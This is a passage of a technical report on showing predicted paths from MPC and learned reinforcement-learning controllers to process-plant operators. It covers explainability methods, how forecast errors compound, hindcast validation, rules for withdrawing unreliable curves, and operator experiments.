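The rollout is in one respect a better forecast than an MPC's planned path, because a policy is the same function at every step. If the model is perfect, no new disturbance arrives and the policy is deterministic, the plant will follow the rollout exactly. Replanning can take an MPC away from its planned path even with a perfect model, as in Rawlings's small example.

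The policy's later reactions matter even more when the future is uncertain. If a disturbance heats the column after twenty minutes in some of the simulated futures, the policy cuts the steam in those, so the band of possible temperatures stays narrower than it would with a fixed move plan. Engineers can get the same benefit from an MPC by simulating its replanning as well, but this requires solving an optimisation problem at every simulated step, or 120 for a two-hour forecast with a sample each minute. Evaluating a trained policy is fast, which Bloor and colleagues list among the main advantages of reinforcement learning.

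The rollout's weakness is that a model-free policy doesn't use it to choose the action. If someone changed the model so that every forecast temperature came out 1 °C higher, an MPC would move the steam differently, but a model-free policy would output the same action because the simulator that draws the curve sends nothing back to it. The curve shows the operator what will probably happen, but the operator may easily misread it as showing why the controller cut the steam.

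*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) makes the same objection to an earlier method that explained actions by simulating the policy. It calls such explanations "not sound" because they aren't tied to the calculation that produced the preference. How far the objection applies depends on the controller. It doesn't apply to PETS, which chose its action by comparing forecasts. With MuZero, it applies to temperatures from an added decoder but not to the planned moves, which are part of MuZero's reasoning. Trajectories like the one on the screen shaped Dreamer's policy during training, but this particular one had no influence on the present action. Much the same is true of a model-free policy that learned in the same simulator, and a rollout of it at least shows the kind of consequence that training rewarded.

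A designer can also use the forecast to screen actions. The software could compute the rollout before it sends an action to the plant, and block the action if the forecast crosses a limit. The forecast would then be the reason for every blocked action, but for an action that passes, it would show only that the predicted path stayed within the limits.

The forecast alone may be enough for an operator deciding whether to leave the controller on, because it gives the time and size of a predicted limit crossing whether or not the forecast influenced the controller's action. An engineer who wants to know why the policy tends to adjust steam rather than reflux needs information beyond the forecast.

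### Forecasts that controllers learn as explanations

Several researchers have tried to extract the expected future from the controller itself. Many algorithms learn a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the total future reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that the expected outcome can't in general be recovered from Q-values after training. In the paper's counterexample, two first actions lead to two different states, and from either state the best next action earns a reward of 2. Both first actions therefore have a Q-value of 2, so the Q-value doesn't distinguish between the two futures.

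The proof concerns only what can be inferred from the values alone, and it assumes that several policies are equally good. It does not rule out forecasting with a rollout, which uses the policy itself and a model.

Yau and colleagues' solution is to learn what they call a belief map alongside the Q-values during training. The map holds the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits counting for less. The algorithm updates it by the same rule as the Q-values. When both are lookup tables that start at zero, multiplying each state's expected visits by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly the Q-value. This equality is not guaranteed for neural networks, although the method still worked reasonably well with them in the experiments.

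Their blackjack example shows how a forecast and a reason can differ. They trained one player on a small, fixed set of past hands, and it stopped taking cards too early. The belief map showed that the player's values were based on too high a chance of going over 21 with another card. Simulating that player with the true odds shows what will happen to it, but not the mistaken odds that made it stop early. A policy for the column could have the same kind of fault, perhaps from training on data in which high temperatures nearly always led to a shutdown, and an accurate rollout would not reveal it.

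Belief maps don't scale to a plant, however, because they need a cell for every combination of values. Yau and colleagues used 162 cells for a pole balanced on a cart, which has four variables. With only three ranges for each of the 64 CVs at the Burnaby refinery, a map would need about 3 × 10³⁰ cells. Yau and colleagues suggest building the map over a few concepts that people find meaningful instead. The map also adds up visits over the whole future, so it could show that the tray will spend time above 83 °C without showing when.

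Lin and colleagues' controller uses its forecast to choose actions, as an MPC does. The designer first chooses quantities that people understand, which for the column might be minutes above the limit and tonnes of steam. One network predicts how much of each will accumulate after each possible action, and a second combines these predictions into a Q-value for that action. The controller takes the action with the highest Q-value.

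This did not hurt performance in their tests on a simulated lunar lander, the pole on a cart and a strategy game. It also exposed faults. When the cart was close to the left end of its track, the controller still pushed left because, according to the explanation, the pole's angle outweighed the danger of running off the track. Lin and colleagues suggest that the controller had rarely met this situation in training.

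The method has drawbacks for a control room. It predicts accumulated totals, which a display can show as bars but not as curves over time. The controller also chooses from a list of separate actions, so an engineer would have to divide the steam setpoint into steps or adapt the algorithm. The predictions can be wrong about the plant even when the controller used them to make its decision.

Two later methods restore information about timing. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) modifies the controller to predict each of its next N rewards separately instead of one total. An operator would learn when the controller expects a penalty, but not which temperature causes it.

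*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) predicts any chosen outcome at each future step. It avoids rollouts because errors in a dynamics model accumulate and a limited set of simulated paths covers only some of the possible futures. Its algorithm learns the expected total of an outcome over horizons of different lengths. Subtracting the total for one horizon from the total for the next, then adjusting for the lower weight of later steps, gives the expected outcome at the extra step. The algorithm can learn from recorded experience without a simulator. For the column, it might give the probability that the tray is above 83 °C one minute from now, two minutes from now, and so on.

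The test was a simulated taxi that must pick up and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel, in traffic that blocks a tenth of its moves. With ten units of fuel, the predictions showed a likely pickup at steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 to 10. With nine units, they showed the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger from about step 18. The two plots make the change in strategy obvious, although the starting states look almost the same.

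Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the predictions are accurate, which is true on average, but some errors are large. Depending on the event, the worst error in a predicted probability averaged between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the policy chose, and reached 0.78 for one event for actions it did not choose. An operator who asks "why not do this instead?" is asking about those rejected actions. The method has not yet been shown to work on continuous measurements such as temperature, which the paper leaves to future work. It also explains an existing policy, so the objection about soundness applies to it as much as to a rollout.

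### Comparing the policy with an alternative

The method closest to control-room use is a rollout that the user requests by typing a question. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard test process in which two pumps feed four connected tanks, and the controller has to hold the levels in the lower two. The controller is a model-free policy trained in a simulator. A large language model selects a tool to answer the user's question, runs it, and writes an explanation of the resulting plots. One tool runs the policy forward in the simulator to show the expected levels and rewards. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a real plant may have no simulator, but they prefer this approach because it works on a finished policy without retraining.

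Other tools simulate an alternative chosen by the user, which can be a fixed pump voltage, more cautious behaviour, or a different controller, such as one that only switches the pumps on and off. In the examples, the alternative runs for 200 seconds and then the policy takes over again. In one case, the level in the first tank moved the wrong way for a while after a setpoint change, and an operator might well have wanted to intervene. In simulation, the opposite behaviour reduced this problem but made a similar one in the second tank worse, and control was worse overall.

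This is a version of the MPC Elucidator's "What If" button, and it is probably the most useful tool available to an operator of a learned controller. It gives the operator a good reason not to intervene, but it does not prove that the policy avoided the alternative for that reason, since the policy did not compare options when it acted. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) also found in a user study that comparisons are not always the clearest form of explanation.

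The training settings limit how much of the predicted curve can explain the policy's actions. Each step in Kim and colleagues' process lasts 20 seconds, and a reward loses a tenth of its weight with every step into the future. After ten minutes, its weight is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If the rollout shows a level exceeding its limit in half an hour, the operator should take that forecast seriously, but an event that far ahead had almost no influence on how the policy learned to act. A display could mark the point where the weight falls below, say, 10 per cent, here a little over seven minutes ahead.

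With a few worked examples in its instructions, the best language model picked the right kind of tool for 97.5 per cent of 90 test questions. This score measures whether the system interpreted the question correctly. Kim and colleagues themselves judged the written explanations, on selected cases and without operators. In a control room, the curves should stay on the screen beside the text, because they come from the simulator and the text is only the language model's interpretation of them.

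### Plants that already run learned controllers

Kim and colleagues, Hein and Labisch, and Brandner and Lucia all worked with simulated processes, so their results don't show what operators see at sites with commercial learned controllers, such as Yokogawa's FKDPP, Imubit's software for refineries, or the systems that cool some data centres. The type of algorithm isn't enough to determine this, because a vendor may train a policy in an excellent simulator and then install the policy without the simulator. The console can then show only the current action.

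Anyone approving such a controller should therefore ask the vendor which model produces any forecast on the screen, and whether the controller used that forecast to choose its action. The forecast's label should depend on the answer. "Controller's plan" is accurate for PETS. For a model-free policy with a separate simulator, "simulated response" is better, and the date of the simulator's last update should appear next to it, because the vendor can retrain the policy without updating the simulator.

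## Checking that a forecast is accurate enough to display

A forecast curve from a bad model looks as smooth as one from a good model, so someone has to measure the forecast's errors before operators see it. Testing only the next step is not enough, because most learned models forecast an hour ahead by predicting one minute ahead sixty times, each time starting from their previous prediction. A small early error can fade, persist or grow rapidly over those steps.

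### How one-step errors grow

Suppose a learned model of the column, started from the true temperature, predicts the next one with an error of at most ε. From then on it starts from its own slightly wrong prediction. Let L be the factor by which the model stretches a difference between two starting temperatures in one step. If two simulated columns start 1 °C apart and are 0.9 °C apart a step later, L is 0.9. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds at most ε, so after h steps the error is at most

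e(h) = ε + ε·L + … + ε·Lʰ⁻¹ = ε·(Lʰ − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply h·ε if L is exactly 1. For ε = 0.1 °C, this gives:

| Largest possible error (°C) after | 1 step | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| L = 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| L = 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 1.59 | 5.73 | 16.4 |

Someone who tested only five steps ahead would see little difference between these models.

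A plant that stabilises itself has L below 1. With the steam held constant, the column in the earlier examples covers a fifth of the remaining distance to its final temperature in each sample, so L is 0.8 and the error can never exceed 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5 °C, however long the forecast. A tank level has L = 1 because nothing in the tank removes an error, so a forecast that starts 1 cm too high stays 1 cm too high. A runaway process has L above 1. Siemens describes one in its Tennessee Eastman guide, in which the reaction gives off heat and the heat speeds up the reaction. If a forecast for such a reactor starts slightly too hot, its error keeps growing.

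Controllers whose actions are included in a forecast change L. In the same guide, ordinary control loops stabilise the reactor before anyone records data for the MPC's model, so the model describes the plant and its loops together. A policy can also change L in a rollout. The simple policy in the previous section adds half a per cent of steam for each degree below 83 °C, which lowers L from 0.8 to 0.6 and halves the largest possible error to 0.25 °C. A policy that overreacts to late measurements could raise L.

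The formula gives the worst case, in which every error has its full size and the same sign. If the one-step errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the standard deviation after 30 steps would be 0.23 °C for L = 0.9 and 3.8 °C for L = 1.1. Real model errors probably fall between these two cases, since a wrong gain pushes the forecast the same way for many steps.

An MPC's step-response model avoids this kind of growth because it calculates each future point directly from the moves and never uses its own predicted temperature as an input. Some learned models also predict the whole sequence at once. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one called the Diffusion World Model and reports that the resulting controllers performed 44 per cent better than those using one-step models on a standard set of control tasks, though this figure does not measure forecast accuracy.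 *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) keeps the one-step model but uses a hundred networks instead of five, and normalises each network's internal signals to limit how far a prediction can move in one step.

### Measured errors over long forecasts

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested how much the growth of prediction error depends on the plant. They trained neural networks on a simulated three-variable system and varied its stability. When the system was clearly stable, the error soon levelled off. Near the edge of stability, the error grew quickly, and beyond it the error became too large to plot. Adding noise made the forecasts worse but did not make them diverge faster.

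In a stable process plant, small forecast errors need not compound, although the usual account, as in *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, is that they do. An error that levels off can still be too large, and Lambert and colleagues note that in most of their cases the forecast was already useless for control by the time the error leveled off. On the simple system, a model that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural networks. The ranking of models also changed from one system to another, so Lambert and colleagues recommend testing several on every new application.

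Model rankings also change with the forecast horizon. *SmallWorlds* (2025) found that one model, MoSim, had relatively low error over short forecasts, but its error grew exponentially over longer ones. *HaM-World* (2026) reports the same weakness in its own model. Compared with TD-MPC2 on four simulated control tasks, the model had lower error on all four at five steps, on two at ten steps and on none at twenty. For a simulated robot arm, its squared error rose from 1.28 at three steps to 14.05 at twenty, while TD-MPC2's rose only from 3.34 to 3.68. A display that shows a path twenty steps ahead therefore needs a model that has been scored at twenty steps.

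A poor model can also have a flat error curve. *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026) tested forecasts of intensive-care patients over eight steps, feeding each model its own predictions along with the recorded drug doses. One method's error grew slowly only because its predictions had collapsed towards the average patient. On a console, such a model would show the temperature moving towards its usual value whatever the column was doing. Comparing the spread of the forecasts with the spread of the measurements reveals this problem.

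Results from process plants are few and mixed. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, used a week of data from a working water treatment plant in Alberta, with 142 inputs and readings every second. Two neural networks trained to predict only the next step tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps, less than two minutes. Models that looked up the most similar recorded moments and replayed what came next produced realistic membrane pressures for 30,000 steps. Because these models replay recorded data, they cannot drift into states the plant never visited, but they also cannot forecast anything new. The comparison was mainly visual, because similar curves can differ in timing. That suits the paper's purpose of choosing settings for a learning algorithm, but an operator needs to know when a pressure will peak.

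*Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) uses two years of data from the Avedøre wastewater plant near Copenhagen. The model's error grew by only 33 per cent between 100 and 1,000 steps (about 33 hours). At 1,000 steps, its typical error for ammonium was about 0.8 milligrams of nitrogen per litre, in a plant where ammonium ranges up to 12. Two design features cut the error by roughly a tenth at 1,000 steps but made almost no difference at 100, so a 100-step test would have given no reason to include them.

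These figures are probably better than a live display would achieve. The model received the future control moves and disturbances as known inputs, and only 4.4 per cent of the candidate test periods had all the measurements the test required.

The polymerisation-reactor network of Hein and Labisch did well over a much shorter forecast. Its average temperature error rose from 0.019 to 0.026 over ten steps of ten seconds, whereas ten equal errors of 0.019 would have added up to 0.19. If these figures are in the normalised units that the network used, the error rose from about 0.12 to 0.17 °C. The training had minimised the average error over all ten steps instead of the next step alone, which Hein and Labisch find makes such models more robust. But a batch takes 10 to 40 minutes, or 60 to 240 steps, so a good result at 100 seconds is only weak evidence that a curve drawn to the end of the batch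 would be accurate.

The wastewater model's training also gave extra weight to late steps, whereas the networks that collapsed in Alberta had trained on single steps. The plants and models differ too much for a controlled comparison, but training on the horizon the console will show seems a sensible default.

### Using the controller's plan or simulating the controller

If a controller makes a plan, the console can use it to predict the controller's actions. Otherwise, the software has to simulate the controller. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared these approaches on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers trained a separate network to predict a controller's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, which plans explicitly, accuracy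 was 40 per cent when the network received only the current state and action, and 87 per cent when it also received MuZero's plan.

For two controllers without explicit plans, the network received a five-step simulation of the controller in a learned model. When the model was accurate, these simulations gave better predictions than the plans did. The researchers then made the models worse by shrinking their networks, making the game ignore a quarter of the controller's actions, or displaying the player in slightly the wrong place. Action predictions generally lost less accuracy with plans than with simulations.

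A policy simulated in a bad model, whether of a game or a plant, soon receives inputs unlike anything in its training, and its simulated actions stop resembling its real ones. In one test, an undersized model of a box-pushing game let the player push a box through a wall. A planner can still choose sensible moves with a model that gets many details wrong, as long as the model ranks the moves correctly.

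Plans had a much less clear advantage for predicting events. Chung and colleagues also predicted whether the player would stand on a marked square within five steps, and with poor models neither approach was consistently better. Predicting whether a measurement will cross a limit, which an operator may ask about, is more like this task than like predicting the next five steam moves. Five moves in a puzzle are also very different from two hours in a refinery, so the study is a reason to test both the predicted moves and the predicted measurements, but it doesn't show how accurate either will be.

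### Why optimised forecasts are too favourable

Forecasts can be right on average but wrong for the plan that the controller chooses. Suppose an optimiser compares 20 steam plans, each of which would actually take the column to a peak of 83.5 °C, half a degree over the limit. The model's errors for the plans are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. The optimiser picks the plan with the lowest predicted peak, which is usually one whose peak the model underestimates. On average, that prediction is 82.75 °C, which is under the limit. With 200 plans, the average prediction for the chosen plan falls to about 82.4 °C, but the actual peak is still 83.5 °C.

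Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and reinforcement learning researchers usually call it model exploitation. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planners that assign high value to paths that would never succeed in reality. Training can select a policy in the same way (see the previous section).

The effect is probably smaller in a conventional MPC. Its plans all use the same few gains, so their errors are far from independent, and the optimiser has fewer chances to pick a plan that looks good only because of model error. The optimiser can still rely too heavily on an MV whose model overstates its benefit. A neural network can have separate errors in many parts of its input range, which gives an optimiser more errors to exploit.

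Testing on old data may entirely miss this bias towards favourable forecasts, because the operators or controllers who made the recorded moves did not choose them for looking good in the new model. Comparing forecasts for plans the new controller chose with what happened when it carried them out can reveal the bias. The comparison should record the direction of each error as well as its size. If the plant turns out hotter, more expensive to run or closer to its limits than forecast much more often than the reverse, the forecasts are too favourable.

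### When the policy and the model fail together

A rollout is not an independent check on a policy if the policy and the model were trained on the same data. Suppose all the column's records come from a period when each per cent of steam raised the temperature by 2 °C, and the column then moves to a new feed for which the figure is 3 °C. The simple policy described earlier will take the temperature to 83.6 °C, above the limit. The first rollout ends at exactly 83.0 °C and seems to confirm the policy, because both rely on the old gain.

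Learned policies and models are both known to perform worse away from their training data. Bloor and colleagues found that, outside its training range, a standard learned policy tracked setpoints less well than one with a built-in PID controller. In an example from the Siemens guide, engineers checked the MPC's model against new data and found that it fitted two of the five CVs less well. The guide suggests that the MVs had moved much further than in the data used to build the model.

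Comparing several networks trained on the same records may not help, since they can all be wrong in the same way. A model from another source, such as a step test or a simulation based on heat and mass balances, is a better check. The software should also compare the plant's current condition with the range of the training data and withhold the forecast when the condition is outside that range.

Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026) argue in *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* that this rule is necessary but not sufficient. They warn that a simulator with a good average error can still approve unsafe plans when the proposed controls drift from past operation, and that some unsafe plans lie close to familiar conditions. Their software therefore simulates each plan again in pieces, split where a control or disturbance changes. Dividing up the time doesn't change the state a real plant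 ends in, so the software withholds approval if the pieces lead to a different verdict. The check caught 93 of 187 plans that the simulator had wrongly passed as safe for nitrous oxide emissions. It missed the other 94, so it can only supplement measured accuracy.

### Hindcasting on archived data

The main acceptance test is a hindcast, a forecast made from archived data as if at a past moment. The test data should come from after the period used to build the model, because a random sample of minutes would include near-copies of the training data. Coblin and colleagues prepared test data starting one week, one month and three months after training, to capture changes such as rainfall, filter condition and sensor drift. Testing at the same intervals would show a plant how quickly its forecasts become less accurate.

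For each starting time, the software should receive only the data that was available then. A forecast made at two o'clock must not use a laboratory result that arrived at three, even if the archive lists that result under the time the sample was taken. The test should run the same code that will draw the curve, including filters and limits, and record the error for every CV at every horizon.

Each hindcast is worth running twice, once with the actual moves and disturbances to test the model, and once with the planned moves and assumed disturbances to test the curve that operators would have seen.

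Engineers then need to split the results by operating region, for instance by feed rate, product grade and controller mode, and separate steady running from setpoint changes. If the average error is 0.1 °C in steady running, which makes up 95 per cent of the archive, and 2 °C during changes, the overall average is only about 0.2 °C and hides the large errors during changes. Splitting the results also shows how little evidence there may be for some regions. Thirty days contain 360 two-hour forecasts that don't overlap, and a grade that runs 3 per cent of the time accounts for about eleven of them.

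A forecast that is accurate to 0.3 °C on average may still flatten every peak, so an evaluation should report average errors alongside three counts: the limit crossings the forecast predicted, the predicted crossings that happened in the unaltered plant, and the crossings that came without a warning.

Hindcasts test a model only on the kinds of move that the plant has already made. Simethy and colleagues used their wastewater model to predict the effect of raising the oxygen setpoint. In both test periods it predicted more ammonium, even though the bacteria that remove ammonium need oxygen. They suggest that the response depends on the state of the process, and warn that the model has learned associations rather than causes. One possible reason is that a plant tends to aerate harder when ammonium is already high. A model can learn that pattern, pass every hindcast and still give the wrong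 answer to a "What If" question. Testing for this error requires deliberate step changes on the plant or a trusted physical simulation.

### Deciding where the curve should stop

An error of 0.8 °C an hour ahead is hard to judge without comparing it with the errors of simpler forecasts for the same periods. The simplest baseline is "no change", which assumes that every CV will stay at its current value. It is hard to beat when a controller is holding the plant steady, so the comparison should include plenty of periods when the plant was moving. The other baseline is a linear step-response model, which most plants with an MPC already have. A learned model adds cost and risk without benefit if it doesn't forecast more accurately than the step-response model.

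The results for a tray temperature might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Average error (°C) at | 5 min | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | 90 min | 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Step-response model | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Learned model | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.70 |

The learned curve should stop at 60 minutes, because the step-response model is more accurate by 90 minutes, and at 120 minutes even assuming no change is more accurate. The learned forecast must also be accurate enough for the operators' purpose. If they need a forecast accurate to within half a degree to tell whether the tray will reach its limit, the 60-minute forecast is not accurate enough, and the curve should stop at 30 minutes.

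Each CV needs its own forecast cutoff. Simethy and colleagues defined a useful horizon as the longest one at which their model beat a "no change" forecast and kept its error below a fixed limit. Ammonium, nitrate and oxygen passed for the full 33 hours, but nitrous oxide and suspended solids did not pass at any horizon, a difference that a single average over the five variables would have hidden.

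If the forecast is cut off before the plant's dead time has passed, the curve can't show the effect of any move made now, and it is probably better not to display the curve. Otherwise, the console should end the line visibly at the cutoff, with a label such as "no reliable forecast beyond 60 min".

### Checks on the running plant

Siemens tells engineers to check the free response while its controller is still in manual mode. The five forecast bars on the faceplate must start at the CV's present value. If the MVs stay constant, the bars must also show the value at which the CV later settles. The engineer should switch to automatic only after the forecast passes both checks. Siemens adds that a very cautious engineer can first set the MV limits close to the MVs' present values.

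This check takes little effort and catches large faults such as a wrong sensor or wrong units, but an inaccurate model can easily pass it. Bias correction makes any forecast start near the measured value, and when the plant is at rest, even a model with the wrong gains will predict no change. The check is much stronger if the engineer makes a small steam move by hand, holds the steam there, and compares the forecast made just afterwards with measurements from the next few hours. On the slow Tennessee Eastman process, this can take a day. The same test works for a learned model with its actions frozen.

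The display should then run in shadow for some weeks, making forecasts from live data and storing them without showing them to operators. This exposes problems that don't show up in cleaned archive data, such as late readings, clock errors and failed sensors. Engineers can also hide some inputs to test how missing data affects the forecast. When Simethy and colleagues hid up to 360 recent readings from four sensors, the error for each variable rose by less than 10 per cent, but another model's error might rise more.

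If the new controller is disconnected during a shadow run, the plant follows moves that the controller did not choose. The run then can't show what would have happened under the controller's own plans, whose forecasts are likely to be too optimistic. The first weeks with the controller in charge are therefore still part of the test, and operators should know that the display is still being evaluated.

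### Scoring in service and withdrawing the display

The software should archive every forecast that operators see, along with the version of the model and policy that produced it. Once the forecast period has passed, the software can score the forecast using the same horizons, regions and comparison forecasts as the hindcasts. Checking for runs of errors with the same sign, as described for MPC forecasts, will usually detect a drifting plant sooner than checking the monthly average error.

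The plant should decide in advance what makes a curve disappear. After a bad week there is always an explanation, and the people who built the display are the ones most likely to accept it. The rules might look like this, with numbers to suit the plant:

| What the software or staff find | What happens |
|---|---|
| Over the past week, "no change" beat the forecast at the displayed horizon | The console hides that CV's curve |
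| The feed, grade or an MV is outside the range of the hindcasts | The console hides the affected curves until it returns |
| A sensor has failed for longer than the tests covered | The console hides every curve that depends on it |
| Someone has changed the model, the policy or the control loops beneath it | All affected curves stay hidden until new hindcasts pass |
| The plant crossed a limit that the forecast had shown as safe half an hour before | An engineer reviews the case within a day and can hide the curve |

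Hiding one bad curve is better than switching off the whole display, but the console should show why the curve is hidden and keep the past measurements visible. The rules also need a margin, or the curve for a CV near the threshold will repeatedly appear and disappear. For example, the console could hide a curve after one bad week and restore it only after two good ones.

Simethy and colleagues point out that a strict rule refusing every unfamiliar plan also rejects some good ones, and their software can reopen a refused case if its calibrated risk is low enough. A plant can start with strict display rules and relax a rule when stored forecasts show that the curves it hid were accurate. To allow this, the software must keep making and scoring forecasts while the console hides them.

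## Experiments on whether forecasts help operators

An accurate forecast can still fail to help an operator, who may ignore it, misread it or already know what it shows. To test whether a forecast helps, researchers have to compare how people handle the same plant with and without it. In the most detailed such experiment on a process plant, forecasts made people faster but not more accurate. The participants were students, and they saw predicted alarm times instead of curves. Other researchers have tested advice that comes partly from a learned controller, or explanations of what a learned controller predicts.

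### Predicted alarm times on a depropanizer

Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues (2014) recruited 61 chemical engineering students, nearly all in their third or fourth year, for *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*. The students monitored a simulated depropanizer, a distillation column that separates propane and similar light molecules from heavier ones. One screen showed a diagram of the column with 23 live readings, eight of which had alarms. Clicking a reading opened a trend of its last 20 seconds. A second screen listed alarms as they occurred. In the forecast condition, it also listed the alarms the software predicted and the time until each one, such as a high-temperature alarm on the top tray in 12 seconds.

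In each task a fault developed, such as a failing reflux pump or a loss of feed, and the student chose its cause from a list of nine options whenever he or she felt ready. The right cause earned one point, and a wrong cause in the same part of the column earned half a point. The students could not adjust anything, because the software replayed simulations that the researchers had run beforehand.

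Every student did three tasks with forecasts and three without, in random order. The first task in each set of three was unscored practice, which left 122 scored tasks in each condition. The students did not know that these tasks were practice. Adhitya and colleagues also kept the purpose of the study from them, so that nobody would try to make the forecasts look good.

| | With predicted alarms | Without |
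|---|---|---|
| Mean time to diagnosis, all students | 124 s | 144 s |
| Median time to diagnosis | 101 s | 126 s |
| Mean accuracy (0 to 1), all students | 0.648 | 0.701 |
| Accuracy, 21 highest scorers | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy, 20 lowest scorers | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Mean clicks on trends per task, lowest scorers | 3.80 | 5.75 |

The difference in time was statistically significant (p = 0.033) after Adhitya and colleagues excluded six unusually slow diagnoses. If every task is treated as independent, the published means and standard deviations are consistent with a true saving of anywhere from roughly zero to 40 seconds. The difference in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.174). The same rough calculation gives a range from a loss of 0.16 to a gain of 0.05, so a small harm is possible and a large benefit is unlikely.

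Mouse clicks show how the students used the extra time. Across the 19 alarms in the scored tasks, the software gave an average of 28 seconds' notice. Students who used the notice opened the relevant trend an average of 14 seconds before the alarm. But many students didn't use it. When the reflux pump was failing, 17 of the 31 students with forecasts opened the trend for the first variable due to alarm, and only 8 of them did so before the alarm sounded.

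### Why faster diagnoses were not better ones

Adhitya and colleagues suggest that students reached the same conclusions sooner because the forecasts gave them the same information sooner. The design of the faults supports this. A loss of hot oil to the reboiler, which heats the bottom of the column, sets off the same alarms in the same order as a fouled reboiler. To tell the two faults apart, a student has to check the hot oil flow, which has no alarm and falls to zero only in the first case. Seeing the alarms sooner doesn't help distinguish the faults. A predicted path for a tray temperature would have the same limitation.

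Adhitya and colleagues think the students may also have traded accuracy for speed. With forecasts, the lowest scorers made about a third fewer clicks, and 89 per cent of those clicks were on relevant variables, up from 78 per cent without forecasts. The forecasts seem to have directed their attention well, but these students looked at less evidence before answering.

The table isn't enough to conclude that forecasts harm weak operators and leave strong ones unaffected, because Adhitya and colleagues grouped the students by their total score on the same four tasks that they then compared. Students who happened to do badly on the forecast tasks were more likely to land in the low group, so a chance dip in the whole sample would appear larger there. Students in the high group had to score at least 3.5 out of 4, which left almost no room for a difference in either direction. Grouping the students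 by a separate test, taken beforehand, would have avoided both problems. Whether forecasts harm weak operators is still worth testing properly, because the newest operators are the people a plant most hopes to help with a forecast.

About 77 per cent of the students rated the forecasts four or five out of five for helpfulness, although accuracy had not improved. A plant that judges its new display by an operator survey could likewise conclude that the display helps even if operators are no more accurate with it.

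The forecasts in this experiment were also unusually good. *Hybrid model-based framework for alarm anticipation* (Xu, Adhitya and Srinivasan, 2014), the source of the method, uses a dynamic model of the process to predict how fast each variable is changing and converts that rate into the time left before an alarm. In tests on six depropanizer faults, the method predicted every alarm. The students therefore had little or no chance to be misled, and the experiment shows what people gain from nearly perfect short-term forecasts. Xu and colleagues estimated the benefit at around 35 seconds of diagnosis time, somewhat more than the 20 seconds the students saved.

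How a console presents a prediction may matter as much as the prediction's accuracy. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Anticipatory Alarms for Proactive Process Monitoring* describes usability experiments on the layout of an anticipatory alarm display. *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface* (Yin, Wickens and colleagues, 2015) covers predictions shown on a plant schematic, a format closer to a predicted-path display than a list of alarm times is.

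Some evidence suggests that the trend plot is a sensible place for a forecast. In *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries*, eleven people acting as control room operators had to bring a disturbed process back to normal. They typically read the trend panel and then moved the main control slider, and those who succeeded looked back and forth between the two. A forecast drawn on the trend would be where they were already looking when they decided how far to move the slider. The experiment did not include a forecast, so whether one would have changed their moves is unknown.

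### Two testbeds with a working MPC

The depropanizer students had no controller to supervise. Two groups of researchers have built simulators that include one.

Lindscheid, Bremer and colleagues (2016), in *A Test Environment to Evaluate the Integration of Operators*, connected a simulated chemical process to a nonlinear MPC in a mock control room to study operators' trust in such controllers by experiment. Their software includes an editor for building operator screens quickly. An experimenter could use it to show one group the free response, another the planned path and a third neither, while keeping the plant and the controller the same.

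The second is Ranjan and Kaisare's testbed, with the two reactors and separator described in the first section. They modelled their plan on the alarm study by Adhitya and colleagues. Their simulated plant makes a product that turns into an unwanted by-product if it gets too hot. The MPC controls the product's composition by changing temperature setpoints, so an operator who sees a setpoint move has to work out that the MPC moved it because of a composition. The testbed can also record eye movements and brain activity.

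Its MPC screen lists the controller's actions in a table, so testing a predicted path on it would require adding one first. According to the abstract, the paper includes observations on how different people interacted with the automation, but the abstract mentions no comparison of screens with and without forecasts. The abstract by Lindscheid and colleagues describes the equipment and its purpose, and it mentions no such comparison either. The two papers are therefore evidence that specialists think operators' trust in MPC needs experiments, but not that forecasts do or should increase that trust.

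### Advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of a larger trial, which tested a system that predicts failures and tells the operator what to do. The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Unlike the depropanizer students, they could move valves and change pump power, and the plant responded.

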